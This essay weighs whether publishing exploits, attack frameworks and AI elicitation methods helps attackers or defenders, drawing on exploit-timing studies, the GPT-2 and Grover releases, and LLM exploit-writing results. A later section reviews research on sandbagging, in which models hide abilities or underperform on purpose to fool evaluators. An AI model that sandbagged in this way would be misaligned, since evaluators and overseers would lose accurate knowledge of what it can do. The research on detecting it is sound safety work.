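Kenna and Cyentia counted from the release of the patch, and a late patch shortens that interval even if attackers do nothing differently. The 98 days are therefore not a measure of how much time published code saves attackers. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 March and attackers start using both on 1 May. One vendor has a patch ready on 1 March and the other needs until 1 April. The attacks begin 61 days after the first patch and 30 days after the second.

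Exploit code is more likely to come out before the patch when the vendor is slow, so slow vendors may account for some of the 98 days. Users are still worse off, because they have less time to install the patch before attacks begin. But the figure reflects the actions of both vendors and attackers, and the analysis doesn't separate them.

The figure also depends on how long the researchers collected data. Volume 6 put the shift at 47 days. Volume 7 had a longer record, and the gap between the two groups was still widening when the record ended, so another year of data would have produced an even larger number. Kenna and Cyentia told readers not to focus on the exact figure. Their overall comparison of attackers and defenders also changed between volumes. In Volume 6, attackers were ahead for nine of 15 months. In Volume 7, which covered more flaws and counted from the CVE entry, defenders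 were ahead throughout.

The fifteenfold difference has other possible explanations. Attackers and exploit writers are both likely to choose flaws that are easy to use and give control of many machines. Such flaws would attract more attacks even if nobody published code for them. Sometimes attacks come first and lead people to publish code, as Moore said of Metasploit's browser exploits.

Sensor data may also exaggerate the difference. Sensors detect an attack most easily when someone has written a rule for it, and a public exploit gives the rule writer something to work from, so attacks that use private exploits are more likely to go undetected. Kenna and Cyentia checked how soon the rules arrived, but could not count attacks that no sensor detected. Sensors also log failed attempts, including attempts against products that the target doesn't own.

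Kenna had a commercial interest in the result, since its product used the existence of exploit code to help identify dangerous flaws. A hospital deciding what to patch should start with the flaws that have public code, even if attacks prompted the code rather than the reverse, but a researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know whether the code led to the attacks. It would also help the researcher to know which kinds of code lead to attacks, but the analysts counted proofs of concept and weaponised exploits alike.

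Patching speed depended far more on the product than on whether the exploit code or the patch came out first, which made a difference of only ten days. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for those in Linux and SAP software. Kenna and Cyentia attribute part of this gap to frequent automatic updates.

### How soon does exploit code appear?

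Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them. About 4.1% of the flaws had one within a year. Some types of flaw were much more likely to get one than others, which is another reason to doubt that flaws with public code are otherwise similar to those without it.

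Exploits that did appear usually appeared quickly. The median time to publication was two days, although a minority of very late exploits pulled the mean up to 91. *State of Exploit Development*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that 80% of public exploits came out before the CVE entry, by 23 days on average. The two results are hard to reconcile, but delays in the CVE catalogue may be partly responsible. Unit 42 also found that an entry appears on average 40 days after someone assigns the flaw its number, so people can know about a flaw well before the date from which many studies start counting.

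When attackers go on to use a flaw, its exploit code, patch and CVE entry tend to appear close together. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute traced 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. More than half had exploit code by the time the CVE entry was published, and most patches came out at about the same time as the entry. But only about 6% of the 473 were ever used against as many as one in a hundred organisations. A published exploit may go unused, or almost unused, for years, and a small number of flaws probably account for much of the average effect of publication.

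### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, estimated how long that takes using a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

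*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, with a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart point out that people who build private exploits may look for different flaws than people who report bugs to vendors, and may use different methods to find them. Neither study could count someone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so RAND's 5.7% figure would be the same even if an intelligence agency had secretly found half of the flaws in its collection.

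Even so, the numbers cast doubt on Moore's assumption that somebody else had already found any flaw he found. During the years these studies cover, a 90-day wait probably carried little risk that another researcher would publish the same flaw first. But people did most of the searching then, and Project Zero and Anthropic now expect AI to make rediscovery more common, though neither published a new rate.

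### Attack times in 2026

Attackers are getting faster, but it is hard to say by how much. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on Mandiant's investigations, gives one measure of their speed, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds the values for earlier years. Garrity, of the exploit-tracking company VulnCheck, gives a second measure. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a third, which uses the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of attacked flaws.

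| Source | Counting from | Counting to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Patch | First attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| Garrity | CVE entry | First known attack | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | CISA's listing | Median down from 8.5 days to 5, mean down from 61 to 28.5 |

A few zero-days that intruders used for months before anyone noticed can pull the mean below zero, so a mean of −7 days does not imply that attackers exploited most flaws before a patch was released. Rapid7's figure covers only flaws serious enough for CISA to list, and it would fall if CISA listed them faster.

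The acceleration looks more modest in Garrity's data. Attackers had used 23.4% of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day of the CVE entry, down from 28.9% in 2025 and close to the 23.6% that Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026* gives for 2024. They exploited about 200 new flaws within a month of their entries, a similar number to 2024 and 2025, although the number of new entries had grown sharply. The shorter median therefore seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers started exploiting after the first month.

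Organisations now take longer to patch flaws that are already under attack, according to Tenable's *Key Findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), an account of Verizon's annual study of break-ins.

React2Shell was a serious flaw in the server software of React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. It let a stranger run programs on the server without logging in. React's developers announced the flaw and released a patch on 3 December 2025. Within hours, Amazon Web Services saw groups linked to China trying to exploit it. Many of the first public exploits did not work, but Amazon saw attackers trying those too. Working public code followed on 4 December.

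Holding back a working exploit for 30 days would not have prevented those first attacks, because capable groups could start from the announcement and the patch. In the Java attacks of 2012, by contrast, mass infections followed the publication of working code. Withholding code for React2Shell might still have delayed less capable attackers, but only until somebody else wrote a working exploit, which took about a day.

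Language models can do much of the work of writing exploits. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that starts from a CVE entry, sets up the vulnerable program and writes an exploit for it. The system succeeded with 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The professionals whose work Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days per exploit, but the comparison is rough because they were probably attacking harder targets and had to produce more dependable code. Still, for the easier half of flaws, Project Zero's working assumption of no delay between patch and exploit looks realistic.

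VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws added to the CVE list in 2025. It associated much of the growth in exploits with AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which were misleading or useless. These waste defenders' time, and a team that tests its server with a broken exploit may wrongly conclude that the server is safe.

AI can't explain most of the longer trend. Google's average had already fallen from 63 days to −1 by 2024, when models were much worse at writing exploits. By the middle of 2026, cheaper exploits had not led to a matching rise in attacks either. The number of newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of new CVE entries in the first half of the year, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with AI. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces months later, so these percentages will probably rise.

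Some criminals also attack without public exploit code. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the flaws that ransomware gangs were known to have used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. More than half of the flaws the gangs used had become known because someone was already attacking them.

### Before and after the patch

Researchers have good reason, based on these studies, to hold back exploit code until a patch exists. When code came out early, patching was no faster, detection rules arrived later, and users had less time before attacks began. The reason for waiting is weaker when intruders are already using the flaw, as they were with Java, because secrecy then protects fewer people and a public test may help some users. Kenna and Cyentia did not report results for such flaws separately.

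Once a patch is out, the researcher can publish the exploit code or keep it private, but none of these studies compares similar patched flaws under those two conditions. Kenna and Cyentia recommended a longer gap between patch and exploit because organisations install patches slowly, and they praised the 30-day pause that Project Zero had just introduced. Organisations are still slow to patch, but Project Zero has since dropped the pause. To decide whether a pause helps, someone would have to measure how many attackers wait for public code even when they could write an exploit by studying the patch.

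A programme that handles hundreds of flaws a year could measure the effect of publishing exploit code by releasing it for a random half of its patched flaws, withholding the other half's code for a few months, and comparing attacks on the two groups. This experiment would not work for an attack framework such as Empire, which has no CVE entry and no patch date to count from.

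## How to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more

Someone who has built a new attack framework, or a scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into networks, must guess the effects of publishing it before doing so. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the Oxford AI governance researchers Shevlane and Dafoe listed the factors that this guess should take into account.

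They considered only whether a publication causes more deliberate misuse than it prevents. They left out the general benefits of open science and any effect on the pace of AI development. A researcher could therefore accept that a publication helps attackers more than defenders and still have good reason to publish it.

### What attackers gain

A publication doesn't help an attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover a method themselves or get it from each other. They may also read it in another paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard that possibility when deciding whether to publish.

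To benefit from a publication, attackers must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Someone using a Metasploit module has to supply little more than the target, whereas someone following instructions for making a biological virus needs a laboratory. Advice meant for defenders can help attackers too. Caudill's article on ransomware, for example, showed the criminals what to correct.

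The people who gain most are therefore moderately skilled, because beginners can't use the knowledge and experts would have worked it out for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Litvak found signs of both limits, since intruders neglected free tools that were hard to understand and free credential stealers that were worse than those on underground forums.

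The range of attackers who gain from a publication depends on what it contains. If only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If an exploit runs at the press of a button, beginners gain too.

An AI paper may come with a new idea, the code and the trained weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and each helps different people. The idea matters most to skilled teams that had almost reached it. They can write the code themselves after reading the paper, so the code mainly helps people with less skill. The weights mainly help people who can't afford to train the model, however skilled they are. With elicitation, too, a good programmer can build a scaffold from a description, so the finished code mainly helps groups such as a gang without a programmer.

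### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what a publication would tell them. A publication can give them a useful idea or alert them to a danger. The alert is valuable if a system has many possible weaknesses and nobody was looking at the one described, but it adds little if the technology has a single obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defender is sometimes a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and may well have the idea before any attacker does.

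Whether the knowledge then protects anyone depends on how many more people start looking for a fix, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Sometimes detecting the attack is enough. In other cases, the knowledge is no use for defense. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Spreading a fix is easy when a website's owner can change the code once for every visitor, but hard when millions of people must each replace something or change a habit.

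Shevlane and Dafoe argue that most of these points favor publishing software flaws more than publishing other dangerous knowledge. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They also think attackers are fairly likely to find a flaw unaided, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

This fits a web browser that updates itself better than it fits software in general. Kenna's data showed that many flaws in Linux and SAP products stayed unpatched for years, and outsiders found few of the flaws in RAND's collection in any one year.

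### Master keys

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a weakness in door locks. In many offices and apartment buildings, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens every door. Matt Blaze's *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) explained how someone with one ordinary key could make the master key. They need a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and access to the lock their key opens. They try altered keys in that lock, usually fewer than 50 times in all, and learn a little more about the master key each time. The method takes little skill and leaves no evidence.

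Lock makers cannot update installed locks remotely. Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, knew of no simple or completely effective countermeasure to the attack except replacing the system with one that has no master key. Somebody would have to visit every building, and the owners would lose the convenience they had paid for. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show that an attack can be easy to describe and very expensive to fix.

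In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze reported hearing that the lock industry had known of the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Locks that resist the attack already existed, but they had sold poorly to people who didn't know why they might need them. Earlier secrecy was therefore part of the reason no fix was widely used. Publication could do little right away for tenants of buildings with vulnerable locks, but it gave future buyers a reason to choose a different lock.

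Many attackers may also have known the method already. Several people found internet posts on how to make master keys, some up to 15 years old. Blaze issued the public warning only after there were signs that details of the new research were circulating underground. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003), Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, described the techniques as more than 100 years old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course.

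Most of the locksmiths who wrote angry letters to Blaze complained that everyone knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints contradicted each other, but both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths and most people with an office key had never heard of the method. Bram Cohen (2003), in a reply also headed *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked what more secure locks would cost and how often burglars used each method. Those numbers would have been more useful than the letters for settling the matter.

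### An example with invented numbers

Two short formulas show how the factors combine. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of any real case.

Added attacks = N(1 − c)a

Prevented attacks = M(1 − e)f

N is the number of would-be attackers, c is the share of them who would have the method anyway, and a is the share able to use it, each of whom makes one attack. M is the number of attacks expected without the publication. e is the share of the defensive gain that defenders would have had anyway. f is the share of attacks that a fix stops, which depends on how much effort goes into finding a fix, whether one exists, and how widely it spreads.

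| | Patchable flaw | Method without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| N and M | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| c | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Added attacks | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 |
| Prevented attacks | 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 300 | 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 |

Publishing the flaw prevents 200 more attacks than it adds, while publishing the method adds 250 more than it prevents. Only c and f differ between the two columns. If just one of them changes, the result for the method reverses only if f exceeds 0.6, which means defenders stop more than six times as many attacks, or if c exceeds 0.9, which means more than nine in ten would-be attackers already have the method. Smaller changes in both can also reverse it. For example, with c at 0.7 and f at 0.4, publication adds 150 attacks and prevents 200.

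Of the other shares, a would have to fall below about 0.083 to reverse the result, meaning that fewer than one attacker in 12 could use the method. No value of e would reverse it, because the fix would stop only 100 attacks even if defenders learned everything they know from the publication.

The result for the patchable flaw is less certain than it looks, because it depends on what the researcher would do instead of publishing. If the researcher would otherwise stay silent, half of the defensive gain might be lost, as the table assumes. If the researcher would otherwise report the flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor can write the patch without a public exploit, and e might be 0.9. Publication would then prevent only 60 attacks and still add 100. Kenna's records fit this second comparison better, since organisations patched no faster when exploit code came out before the patch. Shevlane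 and Dafoe likewise recommend comparing all the available ways of disclosing something.

The formulas count every attack as equally harmful, regardless of when it happens. They also include added attacks that a fix would stop. Excluding these would reduce the added attacks from 100 to 40 for the flaw, but only from 300 to 270 for the method.

### GPT-2 and Grover

AI researchers took up this argument in 2019. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model of 1.5 billion parameters because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. It released larger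 versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

The resemblance to coordinated disclosure was limited. Project Zero's deadline gives a vendor time to remove a flaw, but no vendor could remove people's willingness to believe fluent text. OpenAI's 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* explains that the company wanted time to study the model with outside partners and to let other people prepare.

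Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction as largely negative, with some saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Rowan Zellers, a member of the team, defended its release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* with arguments from computer security. Zellers argued that defenders have to study the attacks they expect, and that a serious adversary could easily pay the $35,000 it cost to train the largest version, or train a bigger one. Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. Even so, the team at first gave the largest version only to researchers it had checked, more than 30 teams in all. Zellers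 disliked having made up the rules alone and wanted the field to agree on some.

*OpenGPT-2* describes how Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, worked with colleagues to replicate the full GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released their version before OpenAI released the original, and argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, which they had shown it was not. But replication was easy partly because the Grover team had published its work. The OpenGPT-2 team built on Grover's code and reused most of its settings. When researchers justify a release by arguing that attackers could get the capability anyway, the release itself can make the capability easier to get.

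Grover's defenders had hoped that the model would help to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing ones were in the low to mid 90s. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. When OpenAI released a detector in November, with a detection rate of about 95%, it conceded in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the detector would also help people evade detection. In the formulas, f was low, and part of the defensive work increased a.

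By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing or its misuse went unnoticed, so we can't tell from this episode whether withholding a dangerous model works. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the cost of training a model of that class at around $20.

Drawing on these debates, Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than code. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of identifying people by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI research, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

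Their argument suits the text and voice models of 2019 better than it suits a scaffold for hacking. Vendors can patch each software flaw that such a scaffold finds, but no patch stops the scaffold from finding others. So f could be low for the scaffold even if it is high for each flaw.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that their work wasn't unique and that withholding it would achieve little. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside this kind of argument and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

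To see why with the invented numbers, suppose five teams have each found the method without a patch, and each is sure that another will publish it soon. For its own decision, each team sets both c and e to 1, calculates that publishing neither adds nor prevents attacks, and publishes. Each team judged its own influence correctly, but together they caused 250 more attacks than they prevented.

The events of 2019 offer some support for the rule. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-sized version. Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models, had decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and the Grover team had also held back its largest versions. A researcher who published the full model in February, expecting others to do so within weeks, would have misjudged the timing by about six months.

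Connor Leahy, a student, nearly ended the wait sooner. Leahy tried to replicate the full model and announced a plan to release the copy on 1 July, but invited people to argue against it. According to the LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an hour's talk with OpenAI's staff did not change Leahy's mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did. Leahy came to think that researchers need a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody builds something truly dangerous. Leahy's copy was weaker than even the small model that OpenAI had already released, so withholding it protected nobody, and Leahy gave up less by holding back than someone with a working copy would have.

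Then the Brown students published. Holding back fails as soon as one capable team publishes, which becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. If each of five teams independently has a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and with ten teams it is 89%. In a later thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers and concluded that the field had been slow to change how it shares its work.

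The rule makes most sense for a company, funder or conference, whose policy covers many researchers at once. For a single researcher, it is sound if the other teams are few and might follow the example. It is much weaker if a rival has already submitted the same method to a journal or if criminals are selling it. The researcher should then estimate how much sooner publication would give attackers the method, which may be a few weeks, and consider whether defenders could make better use of that time than attackers.

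Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds little to what others have already published. This seems to go too far. Small additions can become dangerous together, which is a good reason to consider a line of research as a whole. But the field cannot withdraw a paper that attackers have already read, and leaving that paper out of c would make the next publication look more harmful than it is.

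### The case for openness

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the history of computer security. They start with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for military ciphers, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They grant that hiding a design may delay an attacker, but argue that people who rely on hiding it stop looking for its weaknesses. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, and published attacks teach other designers what to avoid. They argue that bug bounties, open competitions to choose encryption standards and academic papers on attacks have made systems safer, and they want AI companies to allow similar scrutiny.

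Hall and colleagues, like most of the security profession, favour coordinated disclosure over publishing everything at once. But they note that it is harder to know whom to tell about a flaw in an AI system. If a model can be made to reveal its training data, the researcher might owe a warning to the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict. An elicitation method that works on models from many developers presents a similar difficulty.

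Hall and colleagues respond to the worry about misuse with an analogy to encrypted messaging and Tor, a system for anonymous browsing. Criminals use both, yet security researchers have overwhelmingly supported developing them because the same functions protect dissidents, journalists and victims. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited and say the answer depends on context. The analogy also rests on benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out of their calculation. A scaffold could increase the number of attacks and still be worth publishing because it helps chemists or programmers, and neither paper rules that out.

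Kerckhoffs' principle is good advice for designing a system, but it gives less guidance on whether to publish an attack on a system already in use. The owners of such a system may depend on secrecy whether or not they should, as the owners of master-keyed buildings did. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Swire, who argued that openness helps most when a secret is hard to keep and outsiders can improve the defence. It helps less in a case such as an army's minefield, since the army would learn little from publishing a map of it.

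Hall and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from anonymised data. Companies and governments used to publish records of what people had watched, searched for or told the census, with the names removed. Experts had doubted for years that this protected anyone, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers showed publicly that they could identify people in the records. With no perfect way to anonymise data, organisations became more reluctant to publish it, which suggests that f can be well above zero even for an attack that no patch can stop.

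It took years, though, and it did not help the people in datasets that were already online. Similarly, a published elicitation method could persuade a developer to keep its next model's weights private, but it could not take back copies of an open-weight model that attackers had already downloaded.

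## What defenders gain from published elicitation methods

A published exploit can help defenders. It may push the vendor to fix the flaw. It also lets owners test their own machines, gives the makers of security products an attack to write detection rules for, and alerts people who didn't know they were at risk. A published elicitation method can bring similar benefits, though often to different people. Model developers use it to learn, before release, what a model can do. Outside evaluators and governments use it to check the developer's conclusions. The owners of browsers, cloud systems and other software can use a well-elicited model to look for flaws in their own systems before an attacker does.

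| | Published exploit | Published elicitation method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | The vendor writes a patch | The developer adds safeguards, restricts access or delays release |
| Testing | An owner checks whether a machine is vulnerable | An evaluator checks whether a model is dangerous, or an owner looks for flaws in the owner's own software |
| Detection | A supplier writes a rule that recognises the attack | A security team learns what an intrusion by an AI agent looks like |
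| Alarm | Users learn that a product is unsafe | People learn that existing models can do more than they thought |

### Fixing a model

In April 2026 Anthropic compared its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with an earlier one, Opus 4.6, by asking each to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since patched (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic then gave the new model only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. The model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for this limited release, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring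 LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

Restricting access is the closest thing a developer has to a patch, but it also keeps the model from paying customers. Training away the model's skill at writing exploits would probably weaken other work that customers pay for. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Microsoft had an easier choice after Mimikatz, because it could isolate Windows passwords without removing anything people bought Windows to do.

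Anthropic had run the tests itself, so it could restrict the model without anyone publishing a method. An outsider who builds a better scaffold can also report it privately, and a developer who runs the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and tighten access. Publication might still hurry a developer who ignores the report. In a study by Arora and colleagues, it hurried software vendors, but the study did not cover AI companies.

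### How a weak test makes a dangerous model look safe

The closest parallel between exploits and elicitation methods is in testing. Poor elicitation can lead an evaluator to underestimate a model's capabilities, much as a broken exploit can lead an administrator to think a vulnerable server is secure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers' safety plans depend on the assumption that a model is unable to perform a dangerous task if testers can't get it to.

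Sometimes testers underestimate a model only because they stop too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about two hours when testers allowed 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, and about 14 hours when they allowed 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and finds no point at which extra computation stopped helping.

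Larger budgets do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible gains for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where success rates rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens. AISI also found that models soon stopped improving on a test of medical answers. It suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit.

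Evaluators need to know how long to let an agent run. Publishing this probably gives attackers little, because a criminal whose agent stops halfway through an attack will think of letting it run longer without being told.

### Models with hidden abilities

Evaluators normally can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, because nobody knows its true limit. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can measure the ability with the password, then see how much of it other methods recover without the password. Training the model further on a few good answers was often enough to recover the ability.

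*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) used this design to compare elicitation methods. The team added a second, more resistant kind of test model using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind an ability unless the password appears. They then tried to recover the ability with better prompts, steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) and further training.

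On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend further training whenever evaluators have enough access. An evaluator who can only send prompts might pass a model that an attacker with its weights could easily make dangerous.

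Later work complicates the recommendation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same kinds of test model. Five worked examples in the prompt brought one password-locked model to 51% accuracy, while retraining all its parameters on a small set of correct answers reached only 18% on average. On the circuit-broken version, the examples scored 28% and retraining 29%. The team's own method sorts parts of the network into groups whose activity normally varies together, then adjusts only the parts that depart most from their group's pattern when the model underperforms. It reached 52% on the password-locked model and 39% on the circuit-broken one. These results suggest that evaluators should try several methods, and new ones keep appearing. The team, from Dartmouth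 College, had no part in *The Elicitation Game* but could build on it because its designs had been published.

Hidden abilities are harder to find when somebody is trying to fool the evaluators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify which ones. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every model that was underperforming on purpose. But it also improved some of the other models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Training on a different test, where the model had not been underperforming,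 did not restore full performance.

Researchers trained these models to hide abilities, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms for its own reasons. They released their test models for others to use. This kind of research gives attackers little unless a model has a hidden ability they could use. That could happen if a developer tried to remove a dangerous skill but only suppressed it. Anyone could then retrain an open-weight version to bring the skill back.

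### Bounding what an attacker could do

Redwood Research calls testing what a human adversary could get a model to do "human-bounding" elicitation, to distinguish it from estimating what the model might do of its own accord in situations the tests didn't cover. If a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to get dangerous work out of a model and they fail, lone terrorists who try the same thing would presumably fail too, because the contractors probably outnumber them and are probably more skilled.

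Publication lets the contractors keep up with new methods, but it doesn't reduce the risk. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, both the contractors and the terrorists can get more from the model, and the next test shows a higher level of danger. If the inventor had shared the scaffold only with the contractors, they would have had an advantage over the terrorists, and their failure to elicit anything dangerous would have been stronger evidence of safety. Testers need to hear about any method that attackers already have, but they can be told privately.

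Better access to the model can also give testers an advantage over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage largely disappears with an open-weight model, because attackers can retrain it too.

### Shared testing practice

Even a skilled team can get misleading results from badly run experiments. AISI wrote its elicitation protocol because its own teams used inconsistent methods and struggled to learn from each other's work. The protocol is a checklist with three aims. The first is scientific rigour, so researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot and keep the test questions out of any training data. The second is sharing knowledge within the institute, which includes reporting what failed so that nobody repeats it. The third is craftsmanship,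 such as fixing obvious faults in a scaffold and trying all the promising prompting techniques before concluding that the model lacks a skill.

AISI also uses elicitation to compare attackers who differ in how well they can elicit a model, how much they know about the subject and how much computation they can afford. For example, a plain prompt might represent a novice, and several cooperating agents with a large budget might represent a well-funded group.

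AISI wants people working on safety, security and AI capabilities to develop common tools and norms, and to have places to exchange methods and results responsibly. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, has partly met that aim with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that draws on AISI's protocol. The guide recommends dividing the test questions into three groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use three to look at how the model behaves, 75 to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 22 only once, for the final score. An evaluator who improves a prompt on the questions used for the final score may overstate what the model can do.

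A small evaluator can do better work after reading the guide's advice, while an attacker learns almost nothing from it because an attacker has no use for an unbiased score. The prompts and scaffolds that the evaluator develops from the advice may be more useful to an attacker, but the guide can be public even if those stay private.

### Software owners who search their own code

Firefox is the best-documented case of a software owner using these methods on its own code. In early 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks, and Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws among the bugs Claude had found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). At that stage Mozilla had not run the search itself.

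Mozilla then built its own harness, which *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes. Mozilla used the harness to assign a model one part of the browser's code, tell the model that the code contained a bug and ask it to build a test that triggered the bug. Because the model could run the test, it could discard wrong guesses. In earlier experiments, models had only read the code, and they produced too many false reports for Mozilla to use the approach widely.

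Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including 271 that Mythos Preview found for a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

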